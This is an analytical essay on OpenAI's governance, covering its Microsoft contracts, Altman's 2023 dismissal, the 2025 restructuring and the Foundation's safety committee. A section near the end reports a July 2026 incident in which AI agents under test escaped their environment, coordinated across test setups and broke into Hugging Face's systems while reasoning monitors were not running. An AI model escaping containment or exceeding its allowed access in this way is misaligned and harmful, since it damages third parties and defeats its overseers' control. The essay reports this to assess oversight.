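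At the trial of Musk's lawsuit in May 2026, two former colleagues gave conflicting testimony about whether OpenAI needed so much computing power. Sutskever said "If there is no funding, there is no big computer", and likened the difference capital made to the difference between an ant and a cat, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on AI safety at OpenAI, accepted that commercial products required the computing power but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission", according to Piedmont Exedra, a local news site. The Charter supports Sutskever's view, since it says OpenAI must be at the cutting edge to be effective.

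Microsoft and OpenAI rewrote their contract when OpenAI restructured in October 2025. Microsoft (2025) valued its stake at about $135 billion, or roughly 27% of the company. The stake would have been 32.5% without OpenAI's recent funding rounds. The nonprofit kept the sole right to appoint directors, so Microsoft did not get a matching share of control, and its power still came mainly from the contract.

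Microsoft said in its announcement that OpenAI "is now able to release open weight models that meet requisite capability criteria". The word "now" implies that the earlier contract restricted such releases. The restriction can't have been absolute, since OpenAI had published its two gpt-oss models less than three months before. Still, the contract may have required some of OpenAI's secrecy.

The main terms changed as follows.

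| Subject | July 2019 | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | Microsoft is the exclusive cloud provider | Microsoft loses its right of first refusal; OpenAI commits to buying another $250 billion of its cloud services | Microsoft is the "primary" cloud partner |
| Sales through other clouds | Microsoft is the preferred commercial partner | Microsoft's cloud has exclusive rights to OpenAI's programming interface until AGI | OpenAI can sell all its products through any cloud |
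| Microsoft's licence | Some "pre-AGI" technologies | Models and products through 2032, including those built after AGI; exclusive until AGI | Models and products through 2032; no longer exclusive |
| OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft | Not announced | Continue until a panel verifies AGI | Continue through 2030, up to a total cap |

David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, criticised two of these deals as an expert witness for Musk, whose side was paying him $1,500 an hour. He testified that in both 2023 and 2025 the nonprofit gave up significant value without properly assessing what it got in return. Microsoft's lawyer replied that the nonprofit's stake was worth about $200 billion, and asked what part of its mission the nonprofit couldn't afford. Schizer said it could have had more money. The lawyer also objected that Schizer couldn't value OpenAI's technology. Schizer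 replied that he didn't need to understand AI to judge what a nonprofit's board is responsible for. That is a fair defence of his criticism of the board's process, but his suggestion that the nonprofit got too little depends on a valuation.

### What happened to the AGI clause

The term "pre-AGI" in the 2019 announcement was important to OpenAI's mission because, if Microsoft's rights stopped at AGI, the nonprofit would be free to decide how to use the most valuable thing OpenAI might ever build.

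However, a contract needs a more exact test for AGI than the Charter's definition. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes a report that, under an undisclosed 2023 agreement between the companies, OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. If the report is right, the agreement made the test for AGI depend on investors' returns, and Microsoft would have kept its rights until OpenAI could afford to pay it in full. The public would still have benefited if AGI proved to be worth far more than investors were owed.

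In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI. The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* points out that they named neither the panel's members nor its criteria. In a bigger change, Microsoft's licence now covered models built after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails", through 2032. Microsoft's exclusivity and its share of OpenAI's revenue would still end when OpenAI reached AGI, and its access to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end then or in 2030, whichever came first.

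In a joint statement on 27 February 2026, OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft said that the exclusive licence and the contractual definition of AGI were unchanged. On 27 April, OpenAI (2026) announced that the licence "will now be non-exclusive" and that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison and Directions on Microsoft (2026), a firm that follows Microsoft, read the second phrase as the end of the AGI clause. They are probably right, though OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention AGI or research methods, so the part of the clause about research methods may survive.

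The clause lost the part that protected the mission in October 2025, when Microsoft gained rights to models built after AGI. People usually date the clause's end to April 2026, but that month's revision mostly removed a source of commercial conflict. Before then, AGI would have ended OpenAI's payments to Microsoft, so OpenAI had a financial reason to declare it early and Microsoft had a reason to resist.

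In return for giving up exclusivity, Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of its revenue from reselling OpenAI's products, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026). But OpenAI was also in a stronger bargaining position than in 2019, because by 2026 it could turn to other suppliers. Amazon had said it planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, which planned to use large amounts of Amazon's own AI chips. Directions on Microsoft reports that Microsoft suggested it might dispute the deal but didn't sue.

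### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. The four directors who approved the dismissal were Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and the independent directors Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. OpenAI (2023) said that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which made it harder for the board to do its job. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. The board also removed Greg Brockman as its chairman and expected him to keep his other role, but he left with Altman.

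The board's announcement gave no examples, and many of the details became public only at the 2026 trial. McCauley testified that Altman had resisted oversight and lied, and that directors doubted they could trust what he told them. She said he once wrongly claimed that OpenAI's lawyers had told him GPT-4 Turbo didn't need an internal safety review before its launch in India. She also described an email from Sutskever with dozens of pages of examples of Altman's behaviour, according to Sarkari Forms' *Sam Altman had a bad day in court*. Murati said Altman told "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", as quoted in The Standard's *In OpenAI trial former technology chief says Altman sowed chaos*.

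Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had no warning of Altman's dismissal. He testified that it was "amateur city" at OpenAI and that directors wouldn't give him clear reasons for the decision. He offered to hire Altman and Brockman, partly to stop them from starting a rival company or joining Google or Musk's xAI.

On Monday 20 November, OpenAI's staff sent the board a letter demanding that every director resign and that Altman return. Fox Business' *OpenAI's employees revolt, threaten to quit unless board reinstates Altman and resigns* reported more than 500 signatures from roughly 770 employees, and South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits* later reported more than 700. The signers called the directors incapable of overseeing OpenAI and said they might join the new Microsoft subsidiary that Altman and Brockman would run.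 Microsoft had assured them that there were jobs for everyone there.

The staff also wrote that the board had said letting OpenAI be destroyed would be consistent with its mission, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023). A charity's directors can reasonably hold that view, because the mission is to benefit humanity and the company is only a means to that end. But it was frightening for employees to hear from the people in charge.

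On 21 November, the board agreed to rehire Altman. Sutskever, McCauley and Toner left the board. D'Angelo stayed and was joined by Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, and Bret Taylor, a technology executive who became chair. Efrati, Lessin and Holmes reported in *OpenAI Isn’t Expected to Offer Microsoft, Other Investors a Board Seat* that the new board didn't plan to include investors' representatives. Microsoft got a non-voting observer seat. Altman and Taylor both welcomed this in messages to staff, and Altman thanked Nadella and his colleagues for being "ready to welcome all of us" if the effort to save OpenAI failed.

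### Did money or mistrust bring him back?

Critics see the episode as financial interests overriding a nonprofit board. They can point to the staff's shares and Microsoft's job offer. *Amoral Drift* reports that outside investors were pulling out of plans to buy employees' shares and considering writing down OpenAI's equity to zero. After Altman returned, a sale went ahead in February 2024 that valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier. At the trial, Musk's lawyers also showed texts in which Nadella and Altman discussed possible new directors.

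The other explanation is that the board handled Altman's dismissal badly and lost the staff's trust. WilmerHale, a law firm that the new board hired, reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. According to a summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, WilmerHale found that the directors had acted quickly and had not warned important partners, made a full inquiry or let Altman respond. It concluded that they had the authority to dismiss him, but that his conduct didn't require it. It attributed the decision to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development.

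Taylor and Summers, who oversaw the review, owed their seats to the settlement that brought Altman back. But the summary isn't a whitewash, since WilmerHale also found that the old board had described its reasons accurately. WilmerHale seems to have separated trust from safety too sharply. If McCauley's account of GPT-4 Turbo is right, the directors distrusted Altman partly because he had misinformed them about a safety review.

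Campbell testified that she signed the staff letter to bring Altman back because she feared that OpenAI's employees would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she thought would care even less about safety. Her reason does not fully fit either explanation. Microsoft's offer had changed what a safety-minded employee could achieve by supporting the board. She still objected to OpenAI's drift towards products, and later left.

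The board's mistakes probably explain why so many employees were angry, but the directors couldn't wait for the anger to pass because of Microsoft's offer. Staff who resign together usually risk losing their pay and their team, and the offer removed much of that risk. Microsoft also had rights to OpenAI's technology, so the directors couldn't stop the work by letting the company fail. Nadella testified that if OpenAI had collapsed, "It all just doesn't disappear." A better-prepared dismissal might have succeeded, but the directors would still have needed the consent of people whose wealth depended on the company's value.

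### Drift through staff and suppliers

*Amoral Drift* builds a general theory from this crisis. OpenAI and Anthropic designed their structures to protect directors from shareholders. But a young AI company rarely has enough cash for the scarce researchers and enormous amounts of computing it needs, so it pays partly in shares or rights to future profits. The chapter calls the people and companies who receive them "superstakeholders", because they have a shareholder's interest in profit and can also cripple the company by leaving.

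Shares also make employees and suppliers more willing to let the company take risks. Employees on salary and suppliers on ordinary credit gain little if a risky strategy succeeds, and if it fails they may lose their jobs or go unpaid. A large stake in future profits can make the gamble worthwhile for both. AI researchers have even less to fear from failure because other companies want to hire them. So even directors who are free of shareholder pressure may be unable to choose a safer, less profitable course, and according to the chapter, turning OpenAI into a PBC probably would not have helped.

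The theory explains the speed of the board's defeat well, though its account of what happened inside OpenAI is openly speculative. It is less good at predicting what individuals will do. Sutskever, whose OpenAI stake was worth about $7 billion in May 2026 (Bloomberg Law, *Sutskever Says His OpenAI Stake Worth About $7 Billion*, 2026), took part in removing Altman. Staff can also use the same leverage for safety if enough of them threaten to leave over a reckless release.

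The chapter suggests tying employees' shares to safety, so they receive fewer if accidents happen. But whoever measures safety would then control their pay. Share awards also typically vest after about three years, while some dangers may take much longer to appear. Another idea is to raise cash with bonds that a company need not repay if it meets its social goals, so that it could pay staff and suppliers in money instead of shares. OpenAI's early fundraising suggests that too few investors would lend on those terms.

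### SoftBank's condition

SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, attached conditions to its investment more openly than Microsoft had. It agreed to invest up to $40 billion in OpenAI, $10 billion of which it planned to pass on to co-investors (*Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI*, 2025). Fortune reported that OpenAI had to restructure by the end of 2025 to secure the full amount.

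SoftBank invested $7.5 billion of its own money in OpenAI in April 2025. It paid the other $22.5 billion, three-quarters of the total, on 26 December, two months after OpenAI restructured, according to SoftBank's *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025). SoftBank ended up with about 11% of the company.

OpenAI's directors were legally free to refuse, but refusing would have cost the company money it needed for computing. SoftBank paid in full even though the nonprofit kept formal control, so it seems to have cared more about getting ordinary shares than about removing the nonprofit. This fits OpenAI's explanation in court that recent investors had insisted on a simpler capital structure.

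### Directors with money elsewhere

OpenAI's leaders also have financial interests of their own. Altman has no direct stake in the company, but Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026) reported from a document shown at the trial that he held more than $2 billion in companies that had done business with OpenAI. The largest holding was $1.7 billion in Helion, which is trying to build a fusion power plant. A chief executive in this position could benefit if OpenAI overpaid its suppliers, which would hurt its investors as well as its mission.

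Helion is the most serious case. Altman testified that he suggested a partnership with Helion to OpenAI's directors in late 2022 and vouched for the deal. He later proposed that OpenAI invest about $500 million in Helion at a valuation of roughly $35 billion, according to press reports cited in a letter to him from the House Oversight Committee (2026). Helion's previous valuation was $5.4 billion. If Altman's stake rose in proportion, it would be worth about $11 billion, before allowing for any new shares. The proposal reportedly unnerved some OpenAI employees, who avoided discussing it in writing in case their words ended up in court.

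Cerebras, an AI chipmaker, is a weaker case against Altman himself because his stake was worth only $3.2 million. Brockman and D'Angelo are also investors in the company. Reuters puts its computing contract with OpenAI at $10 billion, and *OpenAI Report Card* puts it at $20 billion. Russell's *OpenAI skeptics ask Calif. AG Bonta to investigate execs' ties* reports that EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of critics, asked California's attorney general to investigate whether OpenAI had followed the state's procedure for approving self-dealing by a charity.

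Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, also runs Sierra, a start-up that builds AI customer-service agents and is an OpenAI "Frontier Partner". Fortune (2024) reported that when he launched Sierra in February 2024, he saw no inherent conflict and promised to withdraw from decisions where the two companies overlapped. Reid Hoffman, an earlier director with other AI investments, had given up his seat to avoid the appearance of a conflict. Not For Private Gain adds that the two bank executives who joined the board in 2026, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run companies that are major OpenAI customers.

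OpenAI handles conflicts of interest mainly through recusal, meaning that people with a conflict leave the decision to others. Altman testified that he was "recused from it on both sides" when OpenAI signed an energy agreement with Helion in 2024. He also held shares in Reddit when OpenAI made a content deal with it, and said that others joined him in the negotiations and the board approved the final terms. He left Helion's board in March 2026 as the companies discussed a larger deal. OpenAI strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy after the 2023 crisis.

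Recusal works fairly well for Taylor if deals with Sierra are a small part of OpenAI's business. It works less well when the chief executive proposes the deal, because the employees who assess it know what their boss wants. Brockman isn't an obvious check on Altman either. The House committee says Brockman has stakes in two start-ups that Altman backed and a share of Altman's family fund. He also has a stake of nearly $30 billion in OpenAI, though he never invested his own money in it, according to the Jamaica Gleaner's *OpenAI president discloses his $30b stake in the company* (2026).

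The House committee asked OpenAI for its conflict-of-interest policies since 2015, and ten Republican state attorneys general asked the federal securities regulator to examine OpenAI before it sold shares to the public. These requests are not findings of wrongdoing, but they revive a concern from 2023. According to press reports cited by the committee, the directors who dismissed Altman knew too little about his investments to judge how he might gain from OpenAI's deals.

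### Anthropic, Amazon and Google

Anthropic relies on Amazon and Google much as OpenAI relied on Microsoft. *Amoral Drift* reports that Amazon and Google had put "staggering amounts of capital" into Anthropic by early 2025, and that large technology companies also supply computing to the start-ups they fund. Google also competes with Anthropic through Google DeepMind.

With two such backers, Anthropic is less vulnerable to either one than OpenAI was to Microsoft in 2023. But its Long-Term Benefit Trust guards against only one of the four kinds of leverage. The trust elects most of the board, so investors can't vote in directors who would put profit first. It can't supply computing power if a partner withdraws, or stop employees from following a dismissed chief executive to another company. If Anthropic's directors dismissed their chief executive over safety, they could face much the same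 threat as OpenAI's directors did.

Amazon's planned investment in OpenAI would give it a stake in both rivals. In principle, this could make it favour caution. In the earlier race example, an investor with equal shares in both labs wouldn't care which one won, and would expect a combined profit of 95 if both were careful but only 80 if both rushed. But Amazon also sells chips and cloud services to AI developers, and it sells more of them when the race is faster.

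## Did OpenAI's nonprofit keep control after the 2025 restructuring?

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed ending its nonprofit's control of the business so that it could give investors the ordinary shares they wanted. The attorneys general of Delaware and California pushed the company into a compromise. Under the October 2025 terms, the nonprofit chooses the for-profit company's directors and can stop a model's release on safety grounds. But it no longer runs the rest of the business, and it gave up its claim to profits above the investors' caps. Nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors also sit on the company's board, and the public knows very little about how they use the powers the nonprofit kept.

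### The plan to end nonprofit control

Under the plan OpenAI published on 27 December 2024, a new public benefit corporation (PBC) would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would own shares in it and hire staff for charitable projects in fields such as health care, education and science. Not For Private Gain points out that this would have given the nonprofit no more say over the company than any other minority shareholder would have.

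OpenAI's case for the plan was mainly financial. Ordinary shares would make it easier to raise capital, and the nonprofit would exchange an uncertain claim on distant profits for shares that could make it one of the world's richest charities. In its May 2025 letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI also defended the restructuring by describing the charity as a means to the mission.

OpenAI needed capital, but this doesn't explain why the nonprofit would have had to give up control. SoftBank later paid its investment in full even though the nonprofit had not given up control.

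### "Not For Private Gain"

In April 2025 a group of legal and AI experts, nonprofit organisations and former OpenAI employees wrote an open letter, Not For Private Gain, to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, Rob Bonta and Kathleen Jennings. It argued that OpenAI was confusing the charity's legal purpose, ensuring that AGI benefits humanity, with building AGI, which was only a means to that end. The signers quoted Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who had once said that "the true mission isn't for OpenAI to build AGI."

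If that is right, the nonprofit's most valuable asset was its control of a leading AI company, and no endowment could replace it. The signers thought that giving up control would breach the directors' duty to the public and exceed the corporation's legal powers (*ultra vires*). They also argued that once the charity no longer controlled the business, the attorneys general would have little power over how OpenAI developed AGI.

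The letter listed six safeguards that the plan put at risk, most of them from Altman's 2023 Senate testimony. The signers expected the plan to end three of them. They cited reports that it would also remove the profit caps, and marked the other two as unknown because OpenAI hadn't explained what it intended.

The letter's argument about purpose is strong because it rests on the wording of the certificate. Its argument about the value of control is weaker. The nonprofit's board had full legal control when it dismissed Altman in November 2023, but it couldn't keep him out. Control was therefore less valuable than the signers assumed, though directors can still use it in quieter disputes where nobody threatens to resign. The signers also didn't explain how OpenAI would raise the money if investors refused to accept the old structure.

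On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control of the new PBC after all. The Delaware Department of Justice attributes the change to "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta. In the same announcement, OpenAI said it would remove the profit caps. Jennings had opened her review in October 2024 and hired an investment bank, Moelis, to analyse the deal. After the May announcement, she and Bonta negotiated for nearly six more months before agreeing not to object.

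### Who appoints and removes the directors

The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds Class N stock in the PBC. Under the agreement that the California Attorney General's Office (2025) signed with OpenAI, this stock gives the Foundation the sole power to appoint the PBC's directors for as long as it holds the stock. The PBC also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell major assets or create most new kinds of shares that can vote on directors.

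The Foundation can remove directors too, but other shareholders share this power. According to Not For Private Gain, the PBC's certificate lets shareholders dismiss directors by a two-thirds vote, up to a third of the board in any twelve months. This would be hard at present, because if the Foundation voted its 26% against a removal, about 90% of the remaining shares would have to support the removal. The Foundation would also choose the replacement. Investors acting together could still remove a director they thought too cautious, and this would become easier if new share issues shrank the Foundation's stake.

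### The mission-only rule and the safety committee

The PBC's directors must balance profit against the mission, like those of any other PBC, except on safety and security questions, where they may consider only the mission. California's agreement extends this rule to every decision of the Safety and Security Committee, but doesn't otherwise define "safety and security". Choosing when to launch a product, for example, is a commercial decision that can also be a safety decision. If OpenAI reads the phrase narrowly, the rule will rarely apply. Not For Private Gain criticizes the rule for not clearly covering lobbying, where the company's interests could easily conflict with the public's.

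The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) is a committee of the Foundation's board, not the PBC's. The agreement requires the Foundation and the PBC to sign a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions. The committee can order changes or halt a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. Its chair cannot sit on the PBC's board but may attend all of that board's meetings. These powers are substantial, but the September 2024 board resolution that sets out their full scope is not public.

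### The 26% stake and the end of the profit cap

Besides its 26% stake, the Foundation received a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. In exchange, it lost its right to all profits above the investors' caps.

Whether this was a good trade depends on how valuable OpenAI becomes. Not For Private Gain cites a 2023 report that the nonprofit owned about 2% of the old company, in addition to its claim on profits above the caps. OpenAI never published the total of those caps, so the table uses an illustrative total of $1 trillion for investors and staff combined. It excludes the warrant and any new shares.

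| Total value of OpenAI | Nonprofit's share, old structure | Foundation's share, new structure |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $10 billion | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | $20 billion | $260 billion |
| $1.35 trillion | $350 billion | $351 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

On these assumptions, the Foundation is better off under the new terms if OpenAI ends up worth less than about $1.35 trillion. If OpenAI is worth several times that, the Foundation is much worse off, because much of the gain goes to investors and staff instead. A higher total cap would raise the break-even point in proportion. OpenAI designed the caps for cases like the bottom row, in which AGI makes one company extraordinarily rich. In that case, the warrant would have to bring in another $2.7 trillion, more than half the company's value, to make up the difference.

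Not For Private Gain also warns that the warrant gives the Foundation a reason to favour speed, which might bias the SSC's decisions about releases. A tenfold rise over 15 years requires growth of about 17% a year, so delaying one model by a few weeks would hardly affect it. The broader concern is fair, since the Foundation's wealth is mostly OpenAI stock, and a long pause that lowered the share price would also leave it less money for grants.

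### What the attorneys general can do

Members of the Foundation's board must be available to meet Bonta's office twice a year, and senior PBC staff every quarter. The Foundation must give him 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a change to the PBC's mission or a cut in its own Class N rights. He can hire experts to review any of these changes at the Foundation's expense. The notice requirement doesn't let him veto a change, so if he objected, he would have three weeks to persuade OpenAI or go to court.

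Bonta may have more leverage under another clause, in which his office agreed not to object provided that OpenAI had given it accurate information and left out nothing material. If OpenAI misled his office during the review, Bonta could argue that his promise no longer holds, although a court would be reluctant to undo a restructuring after investors had paid billions relying on it.

The next table compares the April letter's six safeguards with the final terms. The last column is a judgement.

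| Safeguard | April 2025 letter's expectation | October 2025 terms | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit ranks below the mission | Lost | Only on safety and security | Weakened |
| Leaders owe the public a duty that attorneys general can enforce | Lost | True of the Foundation's directors, who no longer manage the business | Weakened |
| Caps on investors' profits | Reportedly lost | No caps; 26% stake and warrant instead | Lost |
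| Majority-independent board | Unknown | Required, but the PBC's board decides who is independent | Kept |
| Nonprofit governs AGI | Lost by default | No special right over AGI | Lost |
| Stop-and-assist | Unknown | In the Charter that the PBC must publish, but not in its certificate | Weakened |

In a statement after the deal closed, Not For Private Gain called the outcome "a substantial improvement" on the December plan but still contrary to the charitable mission. It added that the attorneys general might supervise OpenAI more closely than before, because they now had specific terms to enforce and regular meetings to ask about them. The California Attorney General's Office said in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that the concessions would ensure that OpenAI used charitable assets for their intended purpose and prioritised safety. The concessions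 Bonta listed also included OpenAI's promise to stay in California, which helps the state but has little to do with the mission.

### One group of people on two boards

The Foundation's power to choose the company's directors is useful only if the Foundation is willing to replace them. At first, every Foundation director except Zico Kolter, who chairs the SSC, also sat on the company's board, so to replace the company's directors, the Foundation's directors would have had to vote out themselves or their colleagues.

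The attorneys general knew about this problem and required annual training for directors who serve on both boards, as well as a second Foundation-only director within a year. In July 2026 OpenAI added two bank executives, David Vélez and Robin Vince, to both boards, which increased the overlap. On 9 September, seven weeks before the deadline, it appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, only to the Foundation's board.

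*OpenAI Report Card* accepts that Christiano's appointment satisfied the requirement, but suspects a "PR move" because it came soon after the Hugging Face incident. Even if publicity was the motive, Christiano is a better choice than the agreement required. It didn't require the second director to know about AI safety, though Not For Private Gain had asked for someone with relevant expertise. Two of the eleven directors can ask awkward questions and vote against a decision, but the other nine can still outvote them.

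Directors can serve on both the Foundation's and the company's boards without neglecting the mission. They know the business better than outsiders would and can act on the Foundation's concerns directly. But if most of them put the company first, the Foundation's powers would mainly protect OpenAI's current leaders from shareholders. *Not For Private Gain* cites a February 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit, partly to fend off a hostile takeover by Musk. Such rights could protect the mission or the current leaders, so giving them to the Foundation doesn't settle which they will protect.

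### Has the safety committee used its powers?

Most of what the public knows about the SSC's work comes from Kolter's testimony on 12 May 2026 in Musk's lawsuit. He said that, besides the two delays it formally requested, the committee had "in many other times" asked for information that ended up delaying a model.

This is good evidence that the committee doesn't approve everything automatically, since Kolter was under oath and described a habit of asking questions as well as two formal decisions. But his answer, as Not For Private Gain quotes it, doesn't identify the models or give the reasons for the delays, their dates or their length. The committee had the same authority from September 2024, so some or all of the delays may have happened before the restructuring. The lack of resistance Kolter reported could mean the company respects the committee, or that the committee has never asked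 for anything that would hurt the company much.

Staffing is a more serious weakness. The SSC's part-time directors oversee a company with thousands of employees. In September 2026 Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff to help them, although it had hired people to make grants. The Foundation also had no chief executive. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the PBC was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety".

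Taylor was answering a question about safety research, which the Foundation was never meant to do, so his answer may sound worse than it was. It is still an odd way to describe a body that can legally stop the company's releases.

If the SSC has no staff, the most likely explanation is that the Foundation's directors haven't asked for any. The agreement entitles the Foundation to free use of the PBC's employees, research and models where it reasonably needs them, and the Foundation's board settles any disagreement about what it needs. The Foundation also has enough money to hire its own experts.

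### The Hugging Face incident as a test of oversight

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The incident followed decisions about how closely to watch an experiment and when to stop it. These decisions concerned safety and security, the one area of the business where the nonprofit had kept its authority.

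Not For Private Gain pieced together what OpenAI's staff knew at each stage.

| Date in 2026 | Events |
|---|---|
| May | A team notices that agents from separate test environments are exchanging messages, but doesn't understand the significance |
| 27 June | Staff trace suspicious activity to the evaluation and advise that stopping it "was not required" |
| 4 July | The agents crash an internal server, which OpenAI then patches |
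| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking evaluations |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that someone has broken into its systems |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes a technical report, and METR and Redwood Research publish a separate investigation |

OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own models were behind the attack, and did so only after Hugging Face raised the alarm. OpenAI later acknowledged that its systems for monitoring models' reasoning "did not run on the evaluations in this incident". One employee said that related incidents had "been happening for a while".

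Not For Private Gain concludes that the attack was foreseeable and avoidable. Anthropic's and Meta's models also got into other organisations' systems around the same time, which suggests that the technical problem is hard and isn't specific to OpenAI. But that doesn't excuse OpenAI's staff, who carried on after being warned in June and early July about this particular set of tests.

OpenAI has said that the SSC would oversee the investigation into the incident. It hasn't said whether anyone told the committee about the earlier escapes, or whether the committee had approved the way OpenAI tested these models.

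Under the agreement, the committee could have known nothing without anyone breaking the rules. Kolter has a right to the safety information that the company shares with the PBC's board, but that right didn't cover the June warning if staff treated it as routine and never sent it to the board. The mission-only rule has a similar gap because it binds directors, while engineers probably made the decisions in June and July. A veto over releases couldn't have helped either, because the agents attacked during testing.

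However, the SSC's authority covers "model development" as well as deployment, so it could have asked for reports of every escape or insisted on monitoring during dangerous tests. It failed at oversight if it did neither, and the company has a worse problem if staff ignored its requests. Either way, the incident shows that the committee's power to halt a release is of little use when nobody tells it what is happening before that point, and its members would need staff inside the company to find out.

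### The Foundation's money

The restructuring has made the Foundation very rich on paper, with interests in OpenAI that its tax filing valued at about $167 billion at the end of 2025. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) breaks this down into $140.2 billion in equity and $26.8 billion in rights to more shares. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), relays a New York Times report that these holdings make the Foundation the largest American charity by assets, ahead of Harvard University and the Gates Foundation.

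The Foundation's grants are tiny compared with its assets. In 2025 it gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations, or roughly one dollar for every $4,000 it owned. By early December 2026 it had approved $1 billion in commitments over eight months and paid out hundreds of millions. Those commitments equal about 0.6% of its assets. American law requires private foundations to distribute about 5% a year, which would be over $8 billion for the OpenAI Foundation, but it is exempt because it is a public charity.

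The Foundation has good reasons for its slow start. It received its stake only two months before the end of 2025 and made its first full-time hires in March 2026. Shares in a private company are also hard to sell, and selling them to fund grants would shrink the block of votes that helps protect the Foundation's chosen directors from removal.

Not For Private Gain argues that OpenAI's forecasts leave little time. Altman said in 2026 that he expected the company to have a system he would call AGI by the end of that year. In October 2025, OpenAI announced that the Foundation would spend $25 billion on health and AI resilience (technical work to reduce the risks of AI). It gave no timetable, and at $1 billion a year the spending would take 25 years.

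The campaign praises the Foundation's choice of subjects and some of the people in charge, including Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder who leads the resilience programme. It also sees a risk that the Foundation will pay for things the company would otherwise have bought itself. In June 2026 the Foundation became a founding partner of RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps American workers adapt to AI, while Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft appeared to be contributing from their corporate budgets.

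Generous grants wouldn't show that the Foundation controls the company, since under the abandoned December plan it would have made grants without having any control.

### The position in December 2026

The agreement requires the PBC to publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year. The Fletcher School's article says every PBC must report publicly, but Delaware law doesn't require it, so the duty comes from the attorneys general. The restructuring closed on 28 October 2025, which suggests that the first report was due by late October 2026. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published one by early December. The company could argue that the agreement sets no date for the first report and that the deadline is the end of the calendar year.

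This is the only term that gives the public, rather than the attorneys general, a regular account of what OpenAI is doing, so even a few weeks' delay would matter. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to use the report to explain what it counts as a safety decision, when the SSC has intervened and what staff the SSC has.

California's investigation led to a lawsuit on 16 November, when Attorney General Bonta sued both the Foundation and the PBC. He had served a subpoena on 30 September. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI put growth ahead of safety, failed to follow its own policies and misled the public about its safeguards. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that the company had publicly disclosed 27 of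 these incidents.

Bonta is asking for court orders to change OpenAI's practices, the surrender of any profits from them, and penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the penalties would come to only $400,000, so the orders matter much more. He is suing under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws rather than enforcing the restructuring agreement. That probably makes the case easier to prove, since he doesn't need to show what the directors knew or whether they put profit first. It also means he could win without anyone learning whether the Foundation did its job.

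Bonta also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling by answering his subpoenas mostly with public material, blog posts and redacted messages. If this is true, the agreement's information rights have worked badly. OpenAI had promised to keep his office informed about its operations, yet he needed a subpoena to ask about the incidents.

The Federal Trade Commission demanded documents in October as part of a wider investigation into whether leading AI companies have put consumers at risk, according to *OpenAI Report Card*. The investigation concerns consumer protection, not the nonprofit's mission, and has produced no public finding against OpenAI. Separately, 42 state attorneys general have been investigating user safety, data practices and child protection since at least June (Stan, 2026, *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*).

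OpenAI filed confidentially in June to sell shares to the public, and reports in September suggested it would list in 2027 or sooner. A listing wouldn't automatically end the Foundation's control, because its right to appoint directors comes from the Class N stock. The Foundation's board could give up that stock, presumably after notifying Bonta. More likely, a listing would weaken the Foundation's control gradually. New shares would reduce its 26% stake, and public shareholders would add to the pressure on nine directors who already answer to both sides. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the SSC's contractual rights would also survive a listing.

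### How far to trust the critics' grades

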